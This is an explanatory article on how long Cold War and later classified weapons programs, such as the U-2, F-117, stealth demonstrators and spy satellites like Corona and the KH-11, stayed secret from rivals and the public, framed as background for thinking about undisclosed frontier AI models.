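# How Long Classified Weapons Programs Stayed Secret, and What That Suggests for Frontier AI

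## What does it mean for a weapons secret to last?

Governments have long hidden some of their weapons, spy planes, satellites and codebreaking methods from other countries and from their own citizens. A few of these secrets lasted for decades and others for weeks. Historians can now say roughly how long many programs of the Second World War and the Cold War stayed secret, and what ended the secrecy, because the governments have since opened their files. That record has become useful for thinking about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a developer can build such a model and use it internally without releasing it. It is an open question how long outsiders would stay unaware of it.

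A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security, and it then limits that information to people whom it has vetted and who need it for their work. The project's existence is usually public. For example, people know that the United States has submarines, but how they perform is classified. A black program is a military or intelligence program whose existence the government does not admit, known in the United States as an unacknowledged special access program. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to the American system in the online library of the Federation of American Scientists, classification only delays disclosure, or "buys time." An adversary may steal the information or learn it through someone's mistake, and if the secret is a scientific fact, the adversary may discover it independently.

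FAS quotes opposing views on how long classification keeps information secret. A 1970 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that it was more reasonable to expect others to have it in as little as one. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, said that talk of this kind "flies in the face of the facts," citing American work on submarine detection that had stayed secret for years, until the war. Both could be right, because neither view specifies which secrets it covers, whom they are kept from, or when the period of secrecy begins.

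### Which secret, from whom, since when

An existence secret is the fact that a program or capability exists. A technical secret consists of the designs, methods or performance figures that a rival would need to copy or counter it. A rough idea of what it can do falls between the two. For example, a rival may know that an aircraft flies higher than its own fighters can reach, but not know the aircraft's maximum altitude.

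These kinds of knowledge stay secret for different lengths of time. FAS points out that carrying out a military operation reveals most of what was secret about it. An adversary may also learn a good deal about a new weapon by watching it in service. Scientific and cryptographic information can need protection for much longer. So a plane can be in full view on a runway while its camera, range and purpose remain secret.

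It matters as much whom the secret is kept from. Most people who ask whether something was secret mean secret from the public, but a rival state with radar, spies and its own scientists may know things that the public does not. The legislature is a third audience. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees of both houses and waited 30 days. The Secretary of Defense may withhold particular details from the committees' reports on national security grounds, in which case only the chairman and the ranking minority member of each committee receive them. A handful of legislators can therefore know about a program while the colleagues who vote on its funding do not.

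How long a secret lasted also depends on whether one counts from the day a government approved the program, from the first working example, or from the first use. Counting from approval gives the longest figure, but it overstates how well people kept the secret, since for the first months there is little to hide except drawings and contracts. Counting from first use leaves out the time when a finished machine existed undetected. The first working example is usually the fairest starting point for measuring how long a working capability can stay hidden.

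Concealment time is the time from a stated starting point until the secret is exposed to a stated audience. Exposure happens when that audience gets good evidence of the secret, whether or not the owner confirms it.

### The U-2, measured several ways

The U-2 spy plane shows how much the answers can differ. Lockheed built it for the CIA to photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. The agency's own history, *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), dates President Eisenhower's approval to 24 November 1954. The plane was nearly a glider with a jet engine, and on 1 August 1955 the test pilot Tony LeVier accidentally took off while taxiing the prototype along a dry lakebed at 70 knots. The first planned flight followed on 4 August.

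Four members of Congress were the next to learn of the U-2. On 24 February 1956 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed two senators, and on their advice he later briefed two members of the House. No one else in Congress was officially told for the next four years. In November 1956 the CIA began to issue lower figures for Soviet bomber production, based on U-2 photographs that it could not mention. Because they had never heard of the plane, some members of Congress suspected that someone had padded the old estimates to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had trimmed the new ones to save money.

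On 7 May 1956, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the civilian agency that later became NASA, announced that the aircraft, developed by Lockheed, would study the weather at heights of up to 55,000 feet. This cover story made the plane's existence public, but the spying program stayed secret, as did the plane's ability to fly about 15,000 feet higher than announced.

The first U-2 spy mission crossed Poland and East Germany on 20 June 1956. Radar operators there detected it but misread its altitude as 42,000 feet. On 4 July a U-2 flew over the Soviet Union for the first time, reaching Leningrad, and another flew over Moscow the next day. Soviet radar detected both planes and fighters tried to intercept them, but Pedlow and Welzenbach recount that the Soviets could not track the flights consistently and did not realize they had passed over the two cities. On 10 July Moscow sent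 a protest note that detailed the routes but blamed a "twin-engine medium bomber" of the US Air Force, although the U-2 was a single-engine plane belonging to the CIA.

Eisenhower had agreed to the U-2 flights partly because the CIA assured him that Soviet radar would probably miss them or catch only vague hints. That belief rested on a study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and on tests against American radars, which were worse than the Soviet ones at spotting high-altitude targets. The CIA's scientific intelligence office had concluded in late May 1956 that the agency should assume the flights would be detected, but the project's leaders seem to have paid little attention. Some of the proof that the Soviets had detected the plane came from the U-2's own film, on which analysts found tiny images of Soviet fighters climbing toward it and falling away again. The owner of a secret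 can evidently be wrong about whether it still holds, which is a reason to distrust any date based only on what the owner believed at the time.

The secret lasted much longer with the public, even though there were clues. The U-2 flew above 60,000 feet, where its silver wings still reflected sunlight after dusk had reached the airliners below, and airline pilots reported fiery objects in the sky. Air Force investigators checked such sightings against U-2 flight logs but could not tell the letter writers what they had seen. Pedlow and Welzenbach attribute more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s to the U-2 and its successor, though this figure rests on what the project's former administrative officer told them. In April 1957 a U-2 crashed during a test, the long search for the wreck attracted reporters, and the *Chicago Daily Tribune* ran a headline calling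 the Lockheed plane a "Super Snooper."

The sightings and the headline were weak evidence that American planes were flying over Soviet territory, and good evidence came only in May 1960. On 1 May a Soviet missile exploded just behind a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted out and was captured. NASA issued a cover story about a missing weather plane. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had brought down an American spy plane, but he left out the pilot so that the US government would keep repeating its story. On 7 May he revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying.

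The table gives the resulting concealment times in completed months, or in days if under a month. It includes the 1957 headline for readers who accept weaker evidence.

| Audience and event | From approval (24 Nov 1954) | From first planned flight (4 Aug 1955) | From first mission (20 June 1956) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members of Congress briefed, 24 Feb 1956 | 15 months | 6 months | Told beforehand |
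| Soviet radar detects an overflight, 4 July 1956 | 19 months | 11 months | 14 days |
| Newspaper calls the plane a "snooper," 12 Apr 1957 | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 8 months | 9 months |
| Khrushchev reveals the captured pilot, 7 May 1960 | 5 years 5 months | 4 years 9 months | 3 years 10 months |

All of these numbers are correct, and the longest is about 140 times the shortest. If Polish and East German radar counts as the rival's, the shortest falls to zero. Someone could cite the two weeks to argue that democracies cannot keep secrets, or the five years and five months to argue that they can, though both figures describe the same airplane. The task force's pessimism looks about right for keeping the secret from Soviet radar operators, and Bush's confidence looks about right for keeping it from American newspaper readers.

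Even a single rival may learn different parts of a secret at different times. In July 1956 the Soviet Union knew that someone was flying over its territory and had a fair idea who, but it misidentified the type of aircraft. Its radar operators improved, and after a U-2 flew over the Soviet Far East in March 1958, Moscow delivered a detailed account of the mission, even though the plane carried special equipment meant to fool radar. Soviet engineers had no U-2 to examine until May 1960, when one came down intact enough for them to identify much of its equipment. Counting from the program's approval, the flights stayed secret from Moscow for 19 months, and parts of the technology for more than five years.

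How long a secret lasts also differs from lead time, the period in which the owner has a capability and its rival has no equivalent. Lead time can outlast the secret, because the rival can know all about an aircraft and still be unable to build one.

### Why exposure and acknowledgment need separate dates

Acknowledgment is official confirmation by the owner. It is easier to date than exposure, because governments confirm things in dated statements while exposure is a matter of judgment, but it can come long after a secret has ended. For the U-2, using the date of acknowledgment makes little difference if the question is when the public found out, since Eisenhower admitted to the program four days after Khrushchev revealed it. But it would overstate how long the program stayed secret from the Soviet Union by nearly four years, because the Soviet government had already complained about it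 in writing.

On 19 July 1956, Washington answered the Soviet complaint by denying that any American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on the days in question. This was true because the planes belonged to the CIA. The State Department printed the Soviet note and the reply in its public *Bulletin* at the end of the month, so any American could read the accusation, but ordinary readers had no way to tell whether it was true.

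Moscow also did not press the matter as hard as it might have. According to the State Department's short official history, *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, the Soviets had nothing to gain from raising the flights in public without firm proof of who was behind them, because that would have drawn attention to their failure to shoot the planes down. The explanation is plausible but a little too neat, given the notes that Moscow did send in 1956 and 1958. Still, it describes two hostile governments that both knew a secret and had their own reasons for not telling the public. Eisenhower seems to have worried more about his own citizens than about Soviet complaints. In July 1956 he told Dulles that "any loss of confidence by our own people" would be a different matter from a protest note.

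The United States acknowledged the U-2 program in stages. A State Department spokesman commented on 7 May 1960. Two days later, the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1960) began by referring to the spokesman's words about the "alleged shooting down" of an unarmed civilian U-2. Eisenhower took full responsibility only on 11 May. Admitting a secret can have quite different effects from having it exposed, even a few days later. In the view of the State Department's historians, Khrushchev would have gone ahead with the coming Paris summit if Eisenhower had denied knowing about the program and the United States had apologized. Once the president had said that he knew, and had defended the flights as necessary, Khrushchev could not let the matter drop without seeming to accept an American right to spy, and the summit collapsed.

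Details of a program can also stay classified long after the government acknowledges it. Pedlow and Welzenbach's history circulated inside the government in 1992, and the CIA published the U-2 portion in 1998 with heavy deletions. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, reports that a 2005 request under the Freedom of Information Act produced a version with substantially fewer cuts. At the time of that request, the program was half a century old and the public had known about it for 45 years.

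The following sections therefore give each program's start date and the event it marks, the date a rival learned of it (if known), the date of public exposure, and the date of acknowledgment. For the U-2, these are 4 August 1955 (first planned flight), 4 July 1956, 7 May 1960 and 11 May 1960. The date a rival learned of the program will be missing most often, because intelligence services rarely announce what they have found out. The rival may have known even where no date is given. Any such list leaves out programs that nobody has yet exposed, so it is biased toward secrets that failed.

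## How long did secret aircraft stay hidden?

After Soviet radar detected the U-2, American engineers learned to shape aircraft so that little of a radar beam returns to its source, which is the main technique behind stealth. They tested many of these aircraft at Groom Lake, the Nevada base better known as Area 51. Soviet and Chinese intelligence may have spotted some of them there, but no dates for any sightings are public, so the figures below cover only how long the aircraft stayed secret from the public.

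The clock starts at first flight. Where the table gives only a year, it is the year usually cited, and the length is approximate.

| Aircraft | First flight | Good public evidence | Time hidden | Acknowledged | Time to acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue (demonstrator) | 1 Dec 1977 | July 1990 at the latest | At most 12 years 7 months | No firm date | Unknown |
| F-117 (squadron service) | 18 June 1981 | July 1986 at the latest | At most 5 years | 10 Nov 1988 | 7 years 4 months |
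| Tacit Blue (demonstrator) | 1982 | 30 Apr 1996 | About 14 years | 30 Apr 1996 | About 14 years |
| Bird of Prey (demonstrator) | 1996 | 2001 or 2002 | 5 or 6 years | 2001 or 2002 | 5 or 6 years |
| RQ-180 (drone, apparently in service) | 2010 | Dec 2013 | About 3 years | Not by Dec 2026 | About 16 years so far |
| First F-47 demonstrator | 2019 | Sept 2020 | Under 2 years | Sept 2020 | Under 2 years |
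| Second F-47 demonstrator | 2022 | Mar 2025 | 2 to 3 years | Mar 2025 | 2 to 3 years |

The two longest times belong to demonstrators, which companies build to test an idea and never send to a squadron.

### The F-117

The F-117 was a night attack aircraft designed to evade Soviet air defenses. Lockheed received the contract on 16 November 1978, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), and flew the first aircraft 31 months later. The first unit was ready for combat on 26 October 1983.

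The public had good evidence of the F-117A by July 1986. At 1:13 a.m. on 11 July, Major Ross Mulhare took off on a training flight from Tonopah, the fighter's base in Nevada. His plane had its lights on and carried reflectors that let air traffic controllers track it. The X-Hunters' *F-117A accident* says the controllers thought they were watching A-7s, an ordinary attack jet, because the military had told them so. About 2 a.m. he crashed near Bakersfield, California, far outside the guarded range, and died. The crash started a 150-acre brush fire that took about 100 firefighters to put out, and armed guards kept reporters four miles away.

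The reporters worked out what had crashed anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed* identified the plane as probably a Lockheed stealth fighter, named the right factory, in Burbank, and said that the Air Force had several dozen of the planes. It also correctly gave the likely base, citing a recent book by the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. A congressional investigator told the reporters, "It is clearly the F-19 that crashed." The Pentagon and Lockheed still refused to admit that the fighter existed.

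John Andrews invented an aircraft called the F-19, and model kits and video games made it so famous that people took it for the real stealth fighter, as The Aviationist recalls in *Mysterious Next-Gen Aircraft Allegedly Spotted Near Area 51* (2026). His version had rounded wings, whereas the real fighter was made of flat panels set at odd angles. A newspaper reader in 1986 could therefore know that the real plane existed, who built it and roughly where the Air Force kept it, and still be entirely wrong about its shape.

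The Pentagon planned to acknowledge the stealth fighter at a briefing in October 1988. It shelved the briefing after objections from leading Democrats, some of whom suspected it was meant to help George Bush's presidential campaign, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing*. The Pentagon acknowledged the plane on 10 November, two days after the election. A spokesman released one photograph and a few dates and numbers, but refused to discuss the plane's size, speed, cost or role in combat.

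Even the photograph revealed little, because it showed the plane from an oblique angle. Aviation Week revealed the true outline on 1 May 1989 with a telephoto picture on its cover. The picture was so grainy that some of the editors thought it unusable, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*. The pilots' families first saw the plane up close at a public showing on 21 April 1990. Counting from the first flight, the fighter's existence stayed secret for at most five years and its outline for almost eight, and the public didn't see it up close for almost nine.

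The Associated Press's *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* called the fighter "a poorly kept secret." Less than two years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) credited Lockheed and the Air Force with fielding it "in complete secrecy" and keeping it secret for eleven years. The Associated Press was closer to the truth about the plane's existence, but the magazine was partly right about its design. The magazine reached eleven years only by counting from the decision to build the plane in 1978 to its showing in 1990.

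### Why demonstrators stayed hidden longer

Lockheed built only two Have Blue aircraft, the smaller forerunners of the F-117. On the night of 16 November 1977, a transport plane carried the first one to Groom Lake in pieces. The transport's crew learned what they had carried only years later, after the F-117 became public, according to Ponder's Air Force article, *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*. The first Have Blue crashed in May 1978 and the second 13 months later. Both pilots ejected and survived, and both wrecks are buried at Groom Lake.

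The F-117 shows how much the location of a crash matters to secrecy. Mulhare's fatal crash outside the Nevada range led to a detailed newspaper story within a day. Reporters had already heard that two to four stealth fighters had crashed on the range, but they knew little about those crashes because no civilian had seen them and no pilot had died. The Air Force later admitted to only one earlier F-117 loss, so the two Have Blue crashes may have fed the rumor.

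A plane in service also involves far more people. Lockheed's F-117 workforce grew from about 75 to a few thousand, with some 500 suppliers. Security clearances took months, so new workers waited in a shop known as "the icebox," where they made parts that revealed nothing secret. Tonopah eventually had 2,500 military staff and 1,000 civilians. Many flew in from the Las Vegas area each week and home four days later, forbidden to tell their families where they had been. By 1988 some of Lockheed's production workers were suing the company over illnesses they blamed on the aircraft's materials, and the lawsuits drew more attention to the plane.

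How long a plane can stay hidden also depends on what it is for. A demonstrator can stay at its test base, but a fighter has to train with the rest of the air force and eventually go to war. F-117 crews flew only at night, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) supposed was to keep anyone from photographing the planes. At first they often waited until an hour after sunset to start work, and slept by day in rooms with blacked-out windows. The Pentagon's main stated reason for unveiling the fighter was that it needed to fly in daylight alongside other units. Thirteen months after the unveiling, it bombed Panama in what the Los Angeles Times' *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter* described as its first use in combat.

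The Air Force kept Tacit Blue secret until it showed the aircraft at the Pentagon on 30 April 1996. Northrop built it to test whether a stealthy plane with a large radar could loiter near a battlefield and watch enemy forces move, in a program that ran from 1978 to 1985. According to the Deseret News' *U.S. kept lid on super secret plane*, John Pike, who followed secret aircraft for the Federation of American Scientists, said that none of the private groups that hunt for such programs had spotted it or even guessed that it existed. Those groups had spent years looking for Aurora, a supersonic spy plane that officials say never existed.

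No outsider exposed Tacit Blue. The Air Force chose to reveal it because the technology was already in service and the program's existence "no longer needs protection," in the words of its news release, which the web page *Stealth planes* reproduces. The secret might have lasted much longer than 14 years if the Air Force had wanted it to.

These totals overstate how hard the demonstrators were to detect, though. Demonstrators stay secret longer mainly because they soon stop flying, and an aircraft in storage is easy to hide. Tacit Blue did not fly in the last 11 of its 14 secret years. If we count only the time an aircraft was flying without good public evidence of it, Have Blue stayed secret for about a year and a half, Tacit Blue for about three years, and the F-117 for as many as five, even though the F-117 program had thousands of staff.

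Boeing's Bird of Prey, a stealth demonstrator from the 1990s, is a similar case with less certain dates. By the usual account, it flew in 1996 and was unveiled in 2002, but Sweetman remembers attending the rollout in 2001. In The Strategist's *Grandma, is that you?* (2026), he also describes a 1992 tour of the workshop that developed it, then part of McDonnell Douglas. He saw chipboard forms that, in retrospect, resembled the aircraft's rear. Although few journalists knew more about stealth, he could not have known what they were.

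The demonstrators behind the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, seem to break the pattern. Boeing and Lockheed Martin designed one each. *F-47*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports that they first flew in 2019 and 2022 and that each flew several hundred hours, but not which company's flew first. Officials disclosed in September 2020 that at least one demonstrator had flown, and described both in March 2025, when the government chose Boeing to build the F-47. No leak forced these disclosures, so the short times in the table reflect what officials were willing to announce and are weak evidence of how well they could have kept the secret. Officials are still hiding what the aircraft look like. Boeing edited its pictures of the F-47 before release, and the Air Force then edited them again.

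### Two drones and a helicopter

The table leaves out two aircraft because their first-flight dates are not public. One is the RQ-170, a stealthy spy drone. By the usual account, someone photographed it in Afghanistan in about 2007, and the Air Force acknowledged it in December 2009. Officials have said little about it since. In early 2026, at the end of the American operation in Venezuela, an enthusiast in Puerto Rico filmed one, but officials never confirmed that it took part. In September 2026, Trevithick wrote in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award* that it was very rare to hear anything about what one of the drone's two known units does.

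The other is the modified helicopter that crashed in Pakistan in May 2011, during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The raiders blew up most of the wreck, but the tail survived, and photographs of it showed a shape that matched no known helicopter. The crash ended the secret within hours, however long it had lasted by then.

Sweetman first reported on the RQ-180, a larger spy drone, in December 2013. A 2024 history of Area 51 by Peter Merlin dates its first flight to 2010, and a unit in California was reportedly flying it by 2019. In October 2020, a photograph of what was very probably an RQ-180 over the Mojave Desert appeared on Instagram. Frank Kendall, while Secretary of the Air Force, hinted at a new spy aircraft without naming it, according to TWZ's *Air Force Chief Hints At Existence Of Clandestine Spy Aircraft*.

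On 18 March 2026 a Greek news site published pictures of a large black flying wing near the air base at Larissa, which it took for a B-2 bomber. Sweetman told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Mysterious Drone Sighting in Greece Leads to RQ-180 Speculation*, that it was "more than likely" an RQ-180, because its rear has a single point where a B-2's has several. Israel reportedly has a similar drone, but he saw no reason for the Israelis to fly it over Greece when they and the United States were at war with Iran, which lies in the opposite direction. Sightings around Larissa continued for almost four weeks, according to TWZ's *New Views Of Massive RQ-180 Stealth Drone Flying Over Greece*.

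The Air Force appears not to have acknowledged the drone as of early December 2026. Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) report in *RQ-180's Likely Role Over Iran Foreshadowed By Secret Cold War Stealth Drone* that the Pentagon did not answer questions about the Greek pictures. The name RQ-180 is a guess based on the RQ-170's.

### The aircraft filmed near Area 51 in 2026

Two films from 2026 may show aircraft that belong in the table. Early on 14 January, Anders Otteson, who films secret test sites for his YouTube channel, was camping by the road to Area 51 when he recorded a triangular aircraft with a thermal camera. A B-2 was flying nearby that night, but Otteson thought the aircraft he filmed looked different because its rear edge seemed straight, while a B-2's is jagged. He told The Aviationist that he still could not completely rule out a B-2 seen under odd conditions (*Mysterious 'Dorito-Shaped'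 Aircraft Spotted at Night Near Area 51*, 2026).

The Aviationist noticed that the aircraft strongly resembles a triangular one photographed over Wichita, Kansas, in February 2014. The link is inferred, but if both pictures show the same type, it has been flying for at least 12 years without acknowledgment.

Sweetman goes further in The Strategist's *We've probably just seen the USAF's secret electromagnetic attacker* (2026). He thinks the aircraft in the film is an uncrewed plane for jamming enemy radar. His main evidence is a slide from a 2010 Air Force briefing, which put proposed systems in italics. A stealthy radar jammer appeared in ordinary type, so he concludes that the Air Force was already paying for it. A triangular plane would suit the job because it has long front edges for antennas and plenty of room for fuel. The slide is decent evidence that such a program existed in 2010.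 The evidence linking that program to the aircraft in the film is much weaker, since it consists of the suitable shape and the Air Force's apparent lack of interest in other jammers.

On 3 June a YouTube channel called Project Fear released a thermal image, filmed a couple of months earlier, of a different aircraft. It had swept wings set far back and large canards (wings near the nose). Otteson vouches for the footage, but he had advised the channel on equipment and was not there for the filming. The Air Force declined to comment.

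The most popular theory is that this was one of the F-47's demonstrators, because the official pictures of the F-47 also show canards. Sweetman suspects an F-47 prototype or a forerunner with the same shape. A forerunner seems more likely, since the F-47 has not yet flown, as far as outsiders know, and its first flight is due in 2028. In *Is This A Glimpse Of The Aircraft That Gave Birth To The F-47?*, TWZ also sees strong indications of a forerunner, but considers a Navy test aircraft and a drone as other possibilities. Some details of the shape may not be real, because consumer thermal cameras can produce false features, as TWZ warns in *Area 51 Mystery Aircraft Prompts Interest In Christmas Tree Stealth Fighter Concept*. If the popular theory is right, the aircraft's shape stayed hidden for roughly four or seven years after its first flight, depending on which demonstrator it was.

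It is also possible that the Air Force let it happen. According to The Aviationist, sensors reportedly surround all the known viewing spots near the base and can detect onlookers well before a test flight, so the crew could have waited for the campers to leave. The outlet raises the possibility that the Air Force wanted to show rivals its progress, but its only evidence is the sensors.

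## How long did spy satellites and spy planes stay hidden?

The Air Force can hide an aircraft on a desert range, but nobody can hide a rocket launch, and a country with good radar can track what the rocket puts in orbit. The Soviet Union could therefore see American satellites passing overhead and only had to work out what each one did. American citizens knew less because their government refused to discuss spy satellites for decades. The United States took 34 to 55 years to acknowledge five of the satellite programs below, though the Soviet military understood one of them within 16 months.

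The clock starts at the first successful launch or flight or, for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the satellites, at its founding.

| System | Start | Soviet knowledge | Good public evidence | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB (radar signals) | June 1960 | Unknown | Unknown | 1998 (about 38 years) |
| Corona (photographs) | 18 Aug 1960 | 29 Dec 1961 at the latest (16 months) | No firm date | Feb 1995 (34 years 6 months) |
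| NRO (agency) | 6 Sept 1961 | Unknown | 9 Dec 1973 (12 years 3 months) | 18 Sept 1992 (31 years) |
| A-12 (spy plane) | Apr 1962 | Unknown | Feb 1964, in part (22 months) | Feb 1964, in part (22 months) |
| Gambit (photographs) | 1963 | Unknown | No firm date | 2011 (about 48 years) |
| Hexagon (photographs) | 1971 | Before Nov 1978 | Before Nov 1978 | 2011 (about 40 years) |
| Jumpseat (signals) | 21 Mar 1971 | Unknown | 1970, before launch | Dec 2025 (54 years 8 months) |
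| KH-11 (digital photographs) | 19 Dec 1976 | 23 Feb 1978 (14 months) | 28 Aug 1978 (20 months) | In stages from Aug 1978 |

### A secret that began in public

In the late 1950s, the American plan to photograph the Soviet Union from space was public. Officials discussed it in open congressional hearings, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower wanted the Air Force's satellite program, Samos, to stay public except for its pictures and operational details. In *Out of the Black*, the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson (2008) found satellite reconnaissance listed in the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961.

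Samos was behind schedule, so on 7 February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret program led by the CIA, as a stopgap. Its satellites would take pictures on film and drop the film to Earth in a capsule. The Air Force called the satellites Discoverer, said they were for engineering research, and announced plans to send up mice and monkeys. According to The Space Review's *Lies, damned lies, and cover stories*, intelligence officials hoped the Soviets would think the payload was too small to hold a reconnaissance camera.

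Within five months, Richard Bissell, who ran Corona, first worried that the cover story was failing, and he asked a colleague how closely an article in *Aviation Week* matched the program. The colleague reassured him that it mixed a few facts with "editorial speculation and obvious deduction" (Richelson, 2007, *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*). Corona's first mission to bring back film, launched on 18 August 1960, produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights.

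President Kennedy then made the whole effort covert, including Samos, which newspapers had already written about. He worried that if the United States openly admitted to spying from space, Soviet leaders would feel obliged to attack the satellites as they had attacked the U-2. Classifying only the spy satellites would have made them stand out, so in March 1962 the Pentagon restricted information about all military space programs, including the purely scientific ones. This burdened harmless projects, whose engineers now needed security clearances too.

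The Navy used a similar trick on a smaller scale. Its GRAB satellite, which recorded Soviet radar signals, shared a body with a genuine scientific satellite called SolRad. Many people who worked on SolRad did not know that another team installed the spying equipment in the evenings. Eisenhower personally approved each use of GRAB over Soviet territory. By the usual account, the government acknowledged GRAB in 1998, two years after it first admitted to collecting signals from space.

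The A-12 was officially secret for a much shorter time. The CIA wanted it to fly higher than the U-2 and several times as fast. By the usual account it first flew in April 1962, and President Johnson announced it in February 1964. But he called it the A-11 and did not mention the CIA, so Americans learned that their country had a very fast new airplane, but not who had ordered it or why.

### What a Soviet general knew about Corona

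The best evidence that the Soviets knew about Corona is an article by a Soviet general in the top-secret edition of the journal *Military Thought* (Vysotskiy, 1962). In the article, which went to press on 29 December 1961, Vysotskiy described Discoverer as an experimental reconnaissance satellite that sent film back by parachute. He counted 25 satellites put into orbit so far and 11 capsules recovered. The Soviets may have guessed earlier, since they had protested against the Discoverer launches from the beginning.

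Vysotskiy underestimated Corona's importance. He thought Discoverer was testing equipment for Samos, which he expected to do the real spying. The Air Force never got a satisfactory successor to Corona out of Samos, and Corona kept flying until May 1972, according to the National Security Archive. So the Soviet general staff could know what the satellite did without realizing that it was America's main source of pictures.

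A CIA informant supplied the article, and by September 1962 the agency had circulated a translation within the government. Senior American officials could read a Soviet description of Corona more than 32 years before their government told the public about it. President Clinton's order of 22 February 1995, reprinted in the CIA's *CORONA*, released the pictures. The CIA said the end of the Cold War had made the release possible.

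The Soviets had little reason to tell the American public what they knew. They stopped protesting in 1962, the year they launched their first photographic satellite. They named it Cosmos 4, described it as scientific, and later used the Cosmos name for more than 2,400 spacecraft of every kind. Western observers recognized early on that the name was a cover, though they could not always tell what a particular Cosmos was for.

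Much less is known about Gambit, which carried a sharper camera than Corona for studying individual sites. Journalists obtained details of several other spy satellites in the early 1960s, but not of Gambit, and The Space Review reports that outsiders did not learn its true nature for decades. The Soviet military could at least have guessed from its orbit that it carried a camera. The lack of American press reports about Gambit is no evidence of what the KGB learned by spying.

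Hexagon succeeded Corona as the satellite for photographing wide areas. American newspapers called it Big Bird, and US officials said in 1978 that the Soviets had identified Big Bird as a photographic satellite. Officials considered declassifying Gambit and Hexagon in 1997 but did not do so until 2011, according to The Space Review's *All's well that's Roswell*. The article attributes a decline in openness to the September 2001 terrorist attacks and to leaders who were less interested in revealing old secrets.

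### The KH-11 and the missing manual

Pictures from satellites that used film could take days or weeks to reach an analyst, which was fast enough to count bombers but too slow to warn of an attack, according to The Space Review. The KH-11, launched on 19 December 1976, took digital pictures and sent them to the ground almost immediately through a relay satellite.

Craig Covault and Philip Klass, two journalists at Aviation Week, worked out most of this by early 1977. They calculated from the rocket that the new satellite weighed about 30,000 pounds. It flew 150 miles higher than Hexagon, which would have been odd for a satellite that used film. Engineers and military contacts gave them hints about digital imaging, and Klass plotted the orbits of two other new satellites to show that they could relay the pictures.

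In *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One...*, Covault (2016) recalls taking the theory to General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Jones told him he was exactly right and asked him not to publish. Jones said intercepted conversations showed that the Soviets took the KH-11 for an advanced weather satellite, so they were leaving their missile silo doors open when it passed over. The magazine held the story for about a year and a half. Jones offered Covault a favor in return, and Covault asked for secret briefings on the Soviet space program.

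William Kampiles, who gave the secret away, had a junior job at the CIA monitoring incoming reports from March to November 1977, and Copy 155 of the KH-11 technical manual was in a file near his desk. According to the appeal ruling in his case, *United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979), he sold the manual to a Soviet intelligence officer for $3,000. He handed over the table of contents and first section in Athens on 23 February 1978 and delivered the rest on 2 March.

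The CIA discovered this only because Kampiles contacted it. That spring he wrote to a more senior CIA employee that he had met a Soviet agent in Athens and gained the man's trust. When CIA and FBI officers interviewed him in August, an FBI agent insisted that he must have handed over a document for the money. He confessed the next day, 15 August, more than five months after the sale. Searchers then could not find Copy 155 in his old office. At the start of the trial, the government disclosed that 13 copies were missing, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Secret satellite manuals missing*. A jury convicted Kampiles, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

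The KH-11's purpose had therefore stayed secret from Soviet intelligence for 14 months. Officials quoted in *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) said the Soviets had since moved some weapons out of the satellite's view, though the officials could not be certain the manual was the only reason. The administration thought it could still check whether Moscow was keeping to arms treaties, because missile silos were not easy to move, unlike weapons such as mobile missiles and bombers.

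The Space Review mentions some evidence for a later date, a cryptic note in a declassified history according to which the Soviet Union did not realize that the satellite could spy until the summer of 1978. Both dates may be correct, because Soviet intelligence could have known about the KH-11 while much of the military still did not. A White House official told Covault that the manual might not have circulated widely in the Soviet military, even months after the sale. All of this evidence comes from the American side, however, and The Space Review's writer has also heard that an Air Force officer was spreading false stories about satellites at the time.

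The American public learned about the KH-11 bit by bit. On 23 August 1978, Marro (1978) mistakenly reported in the Washington Star that the stolen manual described a different satellite, Big Bird. Five days later, Aviation Week published its first KH-11 story on page 22, without mentioning digital imaging. Covault had promised White House officials to release the details gradually. The magazine first mentioned digital imaging about a year later and did not fully describe the relay satellites until April 1990.

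The government itself disclosed the KH-11 just as gradually. The Justice Department named the satellite in its indictment, and Cummings wrote in a published opinion that the manual described a system of "advanced photography." In June 1987 the government declassified the fact that it could obtain satellite pictures almost immediately. A 2012 NRO guide gave the KH-11's launch date and confirmed that it was the first satellite of its type, according to The Space Review's *Piecing the puzzle by piercing the veil*. The NRO later released the code name, Kennen, and explained that it meant "to perceive" in Middle English. Outsiders had known the name for decades but thought it honored the diplomat George Kennan. Forty years after the launch, the government had still not released a picture of the satellite.

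### Why Carter admitted so little

On 1 October 1978, less than seven weeks after Kampiles confessed, President Carter said in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center that the United States photographed other countries from space. The lost manual does not appear to have forced the admission. Documents in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) show that the White House had asked for a study of the question on 30 June. On 7 August, a week before anyone interviewed Kampiles, the secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency urged Carter to make the admission.

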